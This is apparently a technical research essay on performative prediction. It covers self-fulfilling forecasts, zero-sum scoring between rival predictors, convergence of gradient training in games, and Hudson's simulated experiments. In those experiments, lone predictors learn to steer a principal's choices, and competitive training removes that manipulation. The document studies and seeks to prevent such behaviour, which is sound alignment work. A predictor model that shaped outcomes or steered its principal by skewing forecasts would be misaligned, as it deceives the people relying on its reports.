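Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, see an advantage in this, because the fixed point depends on chance in the initialisation rather than on the AI choosing it for its own purpose. They recommend such training where the only fixed point is safe, or where a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe. They think it safer still to ask only about things the forecast cannot influence. The bank example meets neither of their conditions.

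Much of this is easier to follow when the response is linear:

f(p) = p* + b(p − p*)

The fixed point is p*, and b is the slope of the outcome's probability as a function of the forecast. Forecasts are partly self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-defeating when it is negative. At b = 1 every forecast is a fixed point. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, a slope such as −2 or 1.5 can hold only near p*, so results for such slopes apply only there.

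Full retraining replaces the forecast with the frequency that the last forecast produced. Each round multiplies the error by b, so retraining converges if |b| is below 1. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the error by

1 − 2η(1 − b)

Retraining is gradient training with η = 1/2. Smaller steps avoid overshooting, so gradient training converges for every b below 1, however negative, as long as η is below 1/(1 − b). For b = −2, η must be below 1/3.

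### Adding a rival

Let r be the rival's report. With one published forecast p, the publisher's expected zero-sum score under the Brier score is

V = (r − f(p))² − (p − f(p))²

and the rival's is −V. If the rival is an exact detached copy, r equals p but counts as a constant, and the gradient with respect to p comes to −2(p − f(p)) for any f. The copy thus has the same effect as a stop-gradient, even if the developer differentiates through the public's response.

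Two different predictors raise the question of whose forecast to publish. Hudson has analysed an arrangement in which one designated predictor reports first, the others see that report, and their own reports stay hidden until the outcome is known. If f has a fixed point, then in every equilibrium all predictors report the same fixed point, and none of them prefers one fixed point to another. A rival that sees p and knows f can report f(p) exactly, which leaves the publisher with

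V = −(p − f(p))²

This is zero at every fixed point and negative everywhere else, so the publisher no longer gains by announcing that a bank run is certain. Hudson still considers the arrangement second-best, because the fixed point the predictors agree on may be disastrous for the people it affects.

In the linear case, the gradient of this score is −2(1 − b)²(p − p*), which pulls the forecast towards p* for every b except 1. This holds even when forecasts are strongly self-fulfilling, where stop-gradient training moves the forecast away from p*. In the bank example, 60% now attracts the forecast as well. Forecasts that start below 30% move to 10%, those that start between 30% and about 77% move to 60%, and those that start higher move to 90%.

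This wider convergence requires the gradient to include the forecast's effect on the outcome, so the developer needs either a model of how people respond or a policy gradient. It also requires the rival to give the right reply to every forecast the publisher might issue. If the rival's reply to a forecast p is wrong by e(p), the publisher's score rises by e(p)², and the gradient pushes the publisher towards forecasts where the rival's error is large.

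A rival that has to report without seeing p makes the game simultaneous. Write x = p − p* and y = r − p* for the distances of the two reports from the fixed point. In the linear case, the score becomes

V = y² − 2bxy − (1 − 2b)x²

The publisher follows the gradient of V upwards and the rival follows it downwards. For very small steps, this gives

dx/dt = −2(1 − 2b)x − 2by

dy/dt = 2bx − 2y

The matrix of coefficients has trace −4(1 − b) and determinant 4(1 − b)², so both eigenvalues equal −2(1 − b). Training therefore converges to the honest point for every b below 1, the same range as with a stop-gradient.

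The honest point is an equilibrium of this game over a smaller range. If the rival stays at p* and the publisher moves away by x, the publisher's score is (2b − 1)x², which is positive once b exceeds 1/2. The outcome then follows the published forecast more than halfway and ends up closer to it than to the rival's report. With p* = 0.5 and b = 0.75, a publisher that moves to 0.6 shifts the true probability to 0.575 and gains 0.005. (At exactly b = 1/2, moving makes no difference to its score.)

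For b between 1/2 and 1, gradient training therefore converges to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, as can also happen in other games. The publisher moves away from the honest point at first. If b = 0.75, the rival starts honest and the publisher starts 0.10 too high, the publisher's error grows to about 0.154. Meanwhile the rival's report follows the outcome, which removes the publisher's advantage, and both errors then shrink to zero. A publisher that searched over all possible reports would leave the honest point, but no other pair of definite reports is an equilibrium. The rival's best reply is always f(p), which gives the publisher a negative score anywhere except p*, and the publisher could raise that score to zero by copying the rival.

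The table compares three values of b. Gradient results are for very small steps, and a more negative eigenvalue means faster convergence.

| b | Retraining on the last outcome | Gradient training, rival does not see p | Is honesty an equilibrium of that simultaneous game? | Gradient training, rival sees p and replies optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Fails; the error doubles and changes sign each round | Converges; eigenvalue −6 | Yes | Converges; eigenvalue −18 |
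| 0.75 | Converges; each round leaves 75% of the error | Converges; eigenvalue −0.5 | No | Converges; eigenvalue −0.125 |
| 1.5 | Fails; the error grows by half each round | Fails; eigenvalue +1 | No | Converges; eigenvalue −0.5 |

Hudson's other result covers the case where the published forecast is chosen at random. For any zero-sum score and any forecast other than equal probabilities for all outcomes, some continuous f makes that forecast a fixed point but not an equilibrium. In the bank example, 10% is such a forecast. Suppose both predictors report 10% and one of them switches to 70%. Half the time the newspaper publishes the 70%, which raises the probability of a run to 71.8%, and the switcher outscores its rival. The other half of the time it publishes the 10%, the probability stays at 10%, and the rival outscores the switcher. The switcher gains 0.011 on average.

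Gradient training would not discover that jump. Near the fixed point, a random choice of publisher even simplifies training, because in the linear case the expected score is

(1 − b)(y² − x²)

The two errors no longer interact. For b below 1, each predictor does best by being honest whatever its rival reports, and both errors shrink. The same formula holds if the newspaper publishes the average of the two reports. In the linear case, either method removes the range of b between 1/2 and 1 in which training reaches a point the publisher would prefer to leave.

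Oesterheld and colleagues obtain a related result for prediction markets without a zero-sum score. Each trader reports a probability and receives an ordinary proper score, while the outcome depends on the average report, weighted by the traders' capital. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most proportional to its weight. If every trader's weight is small, the market forecast is close to a fixed point. A trader with a large share of the capital can still gain from moving the outcome and can make the market's forecast wrong.

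### A hospital with no accurate forecast

For the intensive care unit that Hudson describes, f(p) is 0.9 up to the 70% threshold for extra care and 0.2 above it. The function jumps over the line f(p) = p, so there is no fixed point.

Full retraining alternates between forecasts of 90% and 20%. Each forecast is wrong about the mortality it causes, which averages 55% over the cycle. Gradient training with the Brier score instead brings the forecast to the threshold and keeps it there. At a learning rate of 0.01, a forecast just above 70% falls by 0.010 on average, and one just below rises by 0.004. The forecast therefore spends about two sevenths of its time above the threshold and five sevenths below it. Average mortality is then

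(2/7)(0.2) + (5/7)(0.9) = 0.7

A forecast of about 70% is right on average, although every patient's chance of dying is either 20% or 90%.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that common training methods, including gradient descent, lead to a stable mixture of models however the world responds to the predictions, even if that response has jumps. To use the mixture, the developer stores the models from the whole run and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes that the mixture caused. For a single probability under the Brier score, with a learning rate of 1/(2t) at step t, the mixture's average loss after T outcomes exceeds that of the best single model by at most (1 + ln T)/T, or about 0.001 after 10,000 outcomes. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the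 model's parameters, which is generally not true of deep neural networks.

This kind of stability is a much weaker condition than honesty. The hospital's mixture passes the test because 70% is the best constant forecast for those outcomes, even though every forecast in the mixture is wrong by about 20 or 50 points. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares the predictor with an expert who knows the true probability given each published forecast. For continuous responses, they prove that a predictor does as well as this expert in the long run exactly when its average error goes to zero. The hospital's forecasts do worse than the expert's in the long run.

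Adding a rival does not stop the publisher's forecast from oscillating around 70%, because f is flat on either side of the threshold and so the publisher's gradient is the same as before. The rival's forecast also hovers around 70%, because the outcome it is trained on keeps switching.

If the doctors responded gradually, an honest forecast would exist, but it would help the patients little. Suppose the share of patients who receive extra care follows a logistic curve centred on 70%, with a steepness of 100. The fixed point is then about 69%, and only 30% of patients get the extra care there. The slope of f at that point is about −14.6, so retraining does not converge to it, and gradient training converges only with a learning rate below about 0.064. A steeper curve requires a smaller learning rate, and with a true threshold no fixed learning rate is small enough.

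### Theory for many performative predictors

The linear example agrees with the general condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove for retraining a single model. They call a response ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most β and the loss curves upwards by at least γ, retraining converges whenever

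ε < γ/β

For a single probability under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2 and ε is |b|, which gives the condition |b| < 1 found above. With the same constants, their theorem for gradient steps guarantees convergence only when ε is below 1/2. This condition depends on the strength of the response but not its direction, so it doesn't reflect how well gradient steps work when forecasts are self-defeating.

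Beyond this threshold, stable points can be hard to find even where they exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the search is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ only slightly exceeds 1. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The result concerns the worst case among models with many parameters. For a single yes-or-no event whose probability varies continuously with the forecast, a developer could find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

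With several predictors, the equilibrium depends on whether each one takes its own influence into account. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, each model is the best one even when we count how changing it would change the data. The paper shows that retraining and repeated gradient steps find stable equilibria efficiently under mild assumptions, but that finding Nash equilibria efficiently requires the game to be *monotone*. In a monotone game, if all the players follow their gradients in very small steps, two training runs that start at different points never move further apart. The simultaneous linear game is strictly monotone only for b below 1/2, although gradient training converges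 for b up to 1.

Their framework covers general games, in which the players' losses need not sum to zero, but the results on stable equilibria also apply to zero-sum scores. When the developer holds the data fixed, the predictor cannot change the rival's score, so subtracting that score alters neither the gradient nor the best model. The same reasoning applies to the multiplayer version of the theorem on mixtures, in which each player also has its own loss. In both cases, competition adds nothing to what a stop-gradient achieves. Subtracting the rival's score does affect Nash equilibria, because it changes how much a player gains by moving the data.

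Training that works for a few predictors can become unstable with many. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several predictors of one outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the price they are forecasting. Each predictor tries to minimise its own squared error, so the game is not zero-sum and they can all do badly together. The outcome falls in proportion to the sum of their models, each weighted by that predictor's influence. The predictors learn by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each parameter by a factor that depends on the gradient and then rescales the parameters to sum to one.

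Piliouras and Yu prove that, with small enough learning rates, the predictors converge to a point that is both stable and optimal from any start at which all parameters are positive. However, for any fixed learning rate, they construct cases in which a large enough total influence on the outcome produces chaos. In these cases, uncountably many starting points exist such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. A single predictor with enough influence can also produce chaos, so competition is not required.

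Ordinary gradient descent on linear forecasts is a simpler example of the mechanism. If the predictors' total influence on the outcome is L, the learning rate has to stay below 1/(1 + L) for training to converge. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an influence of 1 for each predictor, training stops converging at about a hundred predictors, because together they overcorrect. A developer who publishes a single forecast, or an average, avoids this problem because adding rivals does not increase the total influence.

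Predictors can also destabilise one another when each forecasts a different outcome. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives every pair of agents a coefficient for how strongly one agent's deployed model disturbs the other's gradient, and analyses when repeated best responses converge. Suppose each of two forecasters moves both its own outcome and the other's by 0.6 times its error. Either would converge if retrained alone. But if both start 0.10 too high, both are 0.12 too high in the next round, and the errors keep growing. Here too, each agent minimises its own loss, and the losses need not sum to zero.

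Other recent work relaxes the assumptions about the response. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) looks for stable equilibria without restricting how the data react to the players. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers players who act over many steps in an environment that changes with all their policies. It defines stability by evaluating a player's alternative policy in the environment that the existing policies produced, ignoring the changes that the player's deviation would cause. The rewards can take any form, including those of zero-sum games.

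*Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2022) addresses the zero-sum case. A saddle point is a pair of choices at which one player cannot raise a shared objective and the other cannot lower it, and in the paper's problems the data behind that objective depend on the choices. The simultaneous forecasting game has this form, with V as the objective. Its honest point is a saddle point only for b up to 1/2, so a convergence proof that relies on a saddle point would not cover the cases with b between 1/2 and 1 in which gradient training still reaches honest forecasts.

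## General theorems on gradient training in zero-sum games

In the forecasting games so far, gradient training usually moved towards an honest report or got stuck. Other zero-sum games behave worse. The standard example gives each player one number and has the score

V = xy

Player 1 chooses x to make V small, and player 2 chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so it multiplies the distance between them by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not reverse it. If the players take turns instead, the point goes round the equilibrium indefinitely without spiralling in or out.

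In the *extragradient* method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, then return to their starting point and apply those gradients there. In this game, each full step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so 100 steps of size 0.1 shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its original value. The *optimistic* method avoids computing a second gradient by moving along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. It also shrinks the distance to about 0.61 of its original value over the same 100 steps.

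### Descent and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain the circling with a matrix H. Its rows show how each component of the players' gradients changes with every parameter of every player. Like any square matrix, H splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

H = S + A, where S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and A = (H − Hᵀ)/2

If A is zero everywhere, simultaneous gradient training descends a single function, and the game is called a *potential game*. If S is zero everywhere, very small steps leave the size of the gradient unchanged, so training can circle but cannot converge. The game V = xy is of this second kind. Most games have both parts. The split applies to the matrix at each point, and *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that the whole game cannot always be written as the sum of one game of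 each kind.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the cross-derivatives between the players have opposite signs in the two losses, so they cancel in S and remain in A. S, the descending part, therefore contains only the curvature of each player's loss in its own parameters, and A, the rotating part, contains only the interaction between the players.

When two predictors forecast an outcome they cannot influence, neither affects the other's training. If their errors are x and y, their losses under the zero-sum Brier score are x² − y² and y² − x². H then has 2 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere, and both predictors descend x² + y². Neural networks also train independently, because each network's gradient depends only on its own forecasting loss. That loss is not convex in the weights, so a network may still train badly, with or without a rival.

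The gradient dynamics can have a rotating part only if the reports affect the action or the outcome. If a principal's choice varies smoothly with the reports, the cross-derivatives vanish at the honest point, as the local stability calculation showed, but they need not vanish elsewhere. In the linear forecast example, where the rival does not see the published forecast, the rotating part has entries of 2b and −2b everywhere, but the descending part is strong enough to prevent circling for every b below 1.

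### Cycles and averages

In games like rock-paper-scissors, each player has a finite list of actions and learns a probability for each one. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a family of learning rules for these games called "follow the regularized leader". The player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. One rule in this family is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff.

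If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This theorem is for continuous time, the limit of very small steps. The proof tracks the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. Measured in these differences, a set of starting points keeps its volume during play, so it can't collapse onto the equilibrium, and a conserved quantity keeps play from escaping to infinity. If no equilibrium uses every action, play approaches the set of mixtures of actions that are used in some equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium and that equilibrium uses no randomisation, play is certain to converge to it.

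The theorem doesn't cover a predictor that outputs a single probability, because that predictor isn't playing a finite game. It would cover a model that draws its report from a fixed list of probabilities and learns how often to use each one. If the model can't influence the outcome and the true probability is on the list, the honest report has a higher expected score than any other, whatever the rival does. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and learning converges to it.

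Restricting predictors to a fixed menu of forecasts can change the result when the published forecast moves the outcome. Suppose the fixed point is 50%, the outcome follows the forecast with a slope of b = 0.75, and both predictors must choose from 40%, 50% and 60%. If the rival always reports 50%, the publisher gains 0.005 by publishing 40% or 60%. In every equilibrium, the rival reports 50% and the publisher randomises between 40% and 60%, which keeps the rival from matching its report. Under regularised learning, the publisher approaches such a mixture and stops publishing the honest forecast of 50%, although gradient training on a single number would converge to it.

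Even where play circles, its average can converge. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round with the best fixed choice. Suppose neither player's regret exceeds ε, and write v for the average score over the run and x̄ and ȳ for the players' average choices. If V is convex in x and concave in y, then for all x and y

V(x̄, y) ≤ v + ε and V(x, ȳ) ≥ v − ε

Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies. Under the learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, regret falls in proportion to 1/t, even though play keeps returning to where it began.

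Two predictors of a fixed outcome meet the curvature condition under both the Brier and log scores, but they don't need averaging because each converges by itself. In the linear example with one published forecast, the condition holds only for b up to 1/2. When a principal chooses between actions, multiplying the score by the probability of each action can destroy the required curvature. The average must also be over the reports, because averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their forecasts.

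### When looking ahead guarantees convergence

Extragradient and optimistic steps make the last iterate, not only the average, converge to an equilibrium in a wide class of games. Korpelevich's classic 1976 conditions for extragradient are that the game is convex-concave, an equilibrium exists, the gradients are exact, and the step size η is below 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradients change. In V = xy, L is 1, and each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 exactly when η is.

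Exact gradients are rare in machine learning, where each batch of examples gives only an estimate. As Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) note in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, random noise compromises convergence even in games as simple as this one, unless developers reduce the noise or schedule the step sizes specially. A calculation shows how severe the problem is. Suppose each gradient in the game V = xy has independent noise with a total variance of σ². With a fixed step size, extragradient settles at an average squared distance from equilibrium of

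σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²)

This stays close to σ² however small η is, because smaller steps reduce the added noise and the inward pull by the same proportion.

A predictor with a fixed outcome distribution does not have this problem. Under ordinary gradient training with the Brier score, noise of variance σ² leaves an average squared error of ησ²/(4(1 − η)), which goes to zero as the learning rate η does. Looking ahead would slow this predictor's convergence. At η = 0.1 without noise, an ordinary gradient step leaves 80% of the error, while an extragradient step leaves 84%.

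Looking ahead also would not help predictors that underrate an action the principal never takes. Their gradient is zero, so the trial step does not change them and the second gradient is zero too.

### Attractors that are not equilibria

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, ask whether every equilibrium attracts gradient training and whether everything that attracts it is an equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, they show that an equilibrium attracts training if it satisfies a curvature condition, meaning that both gradients are zero and each player's loss curves strictly upwards in its own parameters. Training that starts close enough then converges exponentially fast, provided the steps are small. It converges because the curvature condition makes the descending part of H positive in every direction, and the rotating part can turn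 the path but cannot push it outwards.

The honest equilibrium meets this condition if the principal's choice varies smoothly with the reports and every action has positive probability. Strictly speaking, the condition fails for the weights of a large neural network, because some changes to the weights leave every report unchanged.

The second question has a negative answer. The counterexample of Mazumdar and colleagues is the function

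f = (a/2)x₁² + kx₁x₂ + (c/2)x₂²

which player 1 tries to lower and player 2 tries to raise. If a > c > 0 and k² > ac, training converges to the origin. But player 2 could gain by moving away from the origin in either direction, so the origin is not an equilibrium.

The linear forecast example has this form, with the rival as player 1, the publisher as player 2, and constants a = 2, c = 4b − 2 and k = −2b. The conditions c > 0 and a > c require b to be between 1/2 and 1. The last condition, k² > ac, reduces to (b − 1)² > 0, which always holds in that range. Their theorem therefore covers the case in which training reaches an honest forecast that the publisher would prefer to abandon. Mazumdar and colleagues regard convergence to such points as undesirable, because a player would leave if it were not confined to gradient steps. But this convergence benefits someone who wants accurate forecasts,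 as long as the publisher never learns to search more widely.

In potential games, by contrast, the only attractors of gradient training are local equilibria, where no player can gain from a small change to its own strategy. Predictors that can't influence the outcome they predict are playing a potential game.

### Starting far from the equilibrium

When a single network is trained, its loss measures progress because it falls with every sufficiently small gradient step. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that some games have no such measure for any reasonable method whose parameters stay bounded. A reasonable method converges only to points where all gradients are zero, and it avoids points where every player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a two-player game in which each player's loss grows without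 limit as the parameters move far away, but the only point where all gradients are zero is one that a reasonable method avoids. Such a method must therefore either cycle or send both players' losses to infinity.

This game adds private losses to a zero-sum interaction, but Letcher also gives a purely zero-sum example. The loss of player 1 is

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the loss of player 2 is its negative. With very small gradient steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). This is positive within a distance of 1, except at the origin itself, and negative beyond √2. Play therefore ends up in the ring between these distances and circles there forever. Letcher proves that the extragradient and optimistic methods also fail to converge in this game from almost every starting point, if the learning rate is small enough.

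These are existence results, and a predictor game need not resemble Letcher's examples. When outcomes are fixed, the sum of the two predictors' losses measures progress. With a smooth decision rule, the largest error measures progress as long as all errors start below the 2/β bound derived earlier. Outside that region, nobody has found a general measure of progress for competing predictors.

Another of Letcher's theorems, closer to the competing predictors' situation, shows that even when a game's only resting point is a good one, training may almost always miss it, because the region from which training reaches it can be arbitrarily small. The region around honesty where convergence is guaranteed also shrinks as the principal's choice becomes sharper, though the full region from which training converges may be larger.

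Hsieh and colleagues study what happens when the gradients are noisy and the step sizes shrink over training. They show that gradient, extragradient and optimistic methods then follow the same continuous path in the long run, so they share the same attractors. An attractor may contain no resting point at all. One example changes the original game only slightly:

V = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

For small ε, training ends up circling at a distance of about √(4/3), or 1.15. Extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size, but the outward push from the added term is proportional to the step size, so the push is stronger than the pull once the steps are smaller than about ε.

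In a second example, a stable solution exists at about (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and pushes training that starts outside onto a larger, stable cycle. Averaging over the run doesn't help here, because the average can settle at a point where the gradients are not zero.

The same paper also shows that if small disturbances around a point die away in the continuous dynamics, all these methods converge to it with high probability when started nearby, despite the noise. The honest point meets this condition in the space of reports when the principal's choice is smooth and gives every action a positive probability, so the result then applies to predictors that are already nearly honest. The paper's assumptions exclude a principal who always takes the best-looking action, because the score then jumps.

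Both papers leave open whether such cycles occur in the large networks people actually train. Image-generator training is the main place to look for evidence.

### How hard it is to find a resting point

Recent work in complexity theory gives reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid these failures. The work concerns approximate resting points, where neither player can improve its score at a rate above ε by making a small change. For a single loss, gradient descent finds such a point with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε², even when the loss is not convex.

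*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-hard when neither player's problem is convex, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. An earlier proof by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis applied only when one player's choice restricted what the other could choose. The new proof applies even when each player chooses freely from its own range, as two separately trained networks do.

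That result assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, remove the assumption for methods that learn about the game only by evaluating the score and its gradient. In the worst case, the number of evaluations any such method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even at moderate accuracy.

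The difficulty arises even with simple scores. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic scores in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proves a similar result. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves a weaker form of hardness in two dimensions, which can matter only at very high accuracy because a grid search would quickly find a rough answer.

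Many predictor games are easier than these worst cases. If outcomes are fixed, each predictor has a separate minimisation problem. When one forecast p is published and a rival reports r without seeing it, the game is still easier because r doesn't affect the outcome. Under the Brier score, the rival minimises its squared error, (r − f(p))², which is convex in r for any response f. For smooth scores where one side's problem is convex, known algorithms find an approximate resting point in a number of steps polynomial in the number of parameters and 1/ε.

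However, a resting point of this game need not be an honest forecast. The rival's gradient is zero when r = f(p), and the publisher's gradient is then −2(p − f(p))(1 − f′(p)), which is zero at every fixed point of f but also wherever f has a slope of 1. The guarantee no longer applies when neural networks produce the reports, because the rival's problem is then not convex in the rival's weights.

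### One network on both sides

Training a model against a detached copy of itself has its own complexity theory. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, study scores for which swapping the players' choices reverses the sign:

V(x, y) = −V(y, x)

If the principal treats the two predictors alike, swapping their predictions swaps their scores. Zero-sum games with this symmetry always have a symmetric resting point, where both players make the same choice, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic scores.

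The proof starts from an ordinary game with payoff matrix R, in which both players have the same options. It constructs a quadratic score for a new game from R so that, whenever both players use the same mixture x, each player's gradient is Rx, the list of payoffs in the original game. A symmetric resting point of the new game is therefore a symmetric equilibrium of the original game, and finding symmetric equilibria is already known to be PPAD-hard.

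It follows that no deterministic update rule, applied simultaneously by two players who start from the same point, can reach a resting point in polynomial time in every game of this kind, unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. The players remain identical at every step, so converging would mean solving the hard symmetric problem. This covers simultaneous gradient, extragradient and optimistic updates. It does not cover alternating updates, which make the players differ, but the 2026 results show that finding resting points is hard in general even without symmetry.

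For predictors, the hardness disappears if each report can change independently, because training against an exact copy then only pulls reports towards the truth.

A network adjusts all its reports through shared weights θ. If L(θ, b) is its forecasting loss on action b and D(b) is the probability that the principal takes that action, training moves the weights against

Σ D(b) · ∇L(θ, b), with the sum running over all actions b

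D changes with the reports, and hence with the weights, so this sum need not be the gradient of any function, whereas with a fixed D it would be the gradient of a single loss. In principle, training can therefore cycle even against an exact copy.

This cannot happen if the loss on every action is convex in θ and a single setting θ* minimises all of these losses at once. Each gradient step then either reduces the distance to θ* or leaves it unchanged to first order, however the principal shifts between actions. A linear model trained with the Brier score meets this condition if it can represent the true probabilities. A deep network may also be able to represent them, but its losses are not convex in its weights, so the argument doesn't apply.

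## Experiments that train competing predictors

No theorem covers deep networks that compete on accuracy, so the evidence has to come from training experiments. Hudson published two, both in a small simulated world, alongside the theory of zero-sum scores.

### A world with eight actions

In the simulation, a principal chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight variables describe the context. A neural network with random weights determines the true probability of each outcome, given the context and the action. For every context, a predictor must give a probability for each outcome of each action, 64 in total.

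The principal has a randomly generated utility function and calculates each action's expected utility from the forecasts, combining them by the optimistic rule. It then chooses by *softmax*, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. Softmax extends the logistic rule to more than two actions. The predictors train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log score.

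Hudson includes a forecast's effect on the principal's choice in the gradient, so the incentive to steer that choice is part of training from the first step. Hudson describes this as the simplest way to make predictions performative in a toy environment. It also makes the test demanding, because the gradient pushes a lone predictor towards manipulation wherever a small change in its reports would benefit it.

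### Training with and without a rival

The first experiment compares three ways of training. One predictor trains alone on the ordinary log score. Another, which Hudson calls "exact", trains against a detached copy of itself that gives identical forecasts. The third method gets two competing forecasts from one network through *dropout*, which switches off a random subset of the network's units on each pass. Different subsets, or masks, produce slightly different forecasts. Hudson updates the network once for each forecast, treating the other as a constant. All the models train with dropout, so that differences between them come from the objective.

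Hudson tracks the principal's utility and two measures of accuracy. One measure weights each action by the probability that the principal takes it, which is what the lone predictor's training rewards. The other weights all eight actions equally, so a predictor can't improve it by steering the principal.

The paper presents the results as curves with error bars and gives no values in the text. The lone predictor becomes the most accurate on the actions the principal takes. Its accuracy over all actions rises at first, then drops sharply, and at that point the principal's utility levels off. With either zero-sum version, both kinds of accuracy increase and utility keeps rising. Each zero-sum version differs significantly, in the statistical sense, from the lone predictor in both accuracy and utility.

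The zero-sum predictors are slightly more accurate on the actions taken than on all actions. Hudson attributes the gap to the more extreme distributions that high-utility actions tend to have. An action whose outcomes are all equally likely has only average utility. To be much better than average, an action must concentrate its probability on good outcomes, which makes its outcome easier to predict. Honest forecasts would show the same gap, so it need not be a sign of mild manipulation.

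We learn little about competition from the exact version, since training against an identical copy amounts to supervised learning with a stop-gradient. The dropout version is more informative because its two forecasts differ and the steering term does not vanish. Manipulation did not return despite those differences, but the two zero-sum versions performed very similarly, so competing against a different forecast had no visible advantage over competing against a copy in this experiment.

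Rising accuracy also does not show how close the predictors came to the truth. A forecast that gives all eight outcomes the same probability has an average loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Honest forecasts have the lowest possible average loss, which equals the average entropy of the true distributions. The difference between the final loss and this minimum would measure the remaining error, but the text of the paper does not give it.

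### Removing manipulation that a model has already learned

The second experiment starts with a model that is already manipulative and tests how well further training corrects it. Hudson compares the exact zero-sum objective, the dropout version, and the ordinary log score with a stop-gradient on the principal's choice. The last resembles training on historical data, which the model's forecasts cannot affect.

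The exact version and the stop-gradient behave alike, as expected from their nearly identical gradients. Dropout removes manipulation faster, reaches higher accuracy and gives the principal more utility. Its advantage is statistically significant over the stop-gradient but not over the exact version. The evidence for this advantage seems fairly weak, since the two comparisons measure almost the same difference and only one is significant.

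A stop-gradient might work poorly here because the principal rarely takes the actions that a manipulative model makes look bad. If manipulation lowers an action's probability from one in eight to one in a thousand, the gradient that would correct the forecast becomes 125 times weaker.

Hudson tentatively attributed dropout's advantage first to a wider range of actions and later to the more accurate predictor's incentive to have an action taken.

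A simpler case gives an idea of how large the effect of this incentive could be. Take two actions, the Brier score and the logistic rule with sharpness β. Suppose that dropout adds independent, normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation σ to each report, and that the network underrates one action by much more than σ. Averaged over the masks, the steering term then pushes the report on that action up. Its strength relative to the accuracy term is about

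βσ(1 − D)/√π

where D is the probability that the principal takes the action. For β = 10, σ = 0.02 and D = 0.08, this is 0.10, so the forecast recovers about 10% faster than it would against an exact copy. A sharper choice or noisier forecasts would increase the effect, although the formula becomes less accurate as βσ grows.

This extra push disappears if the principal averages the two reports. Hudson repeated the experiments with averaging and saw no major changes. If dropout kept its advantage in that test, something else must have contributed to it, possibly the number of updates. The dropout version updates the network once for each of its two forecasts, so if the other methods made only one update per batch, dropout would learn faster for that reason alone. The extra updates would less easily explain why it also levelled off at a higher accuracy.

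Recording how often the principal takes each action during training would help distinguish these explanations. If the advantage remained when every method trained on the same mix of actions, a wider range of actions could not be the cause.

### How far the robustness checks reach

Besides averaging the reports, Hudson made four other changes, none of which altered the results in a major way:

- giving positive probability only to actions with above-median expected utility
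- replacing the log score with the Brier score
- using more than two forecasts to compute the zero-sum score
- training the model on historical data first

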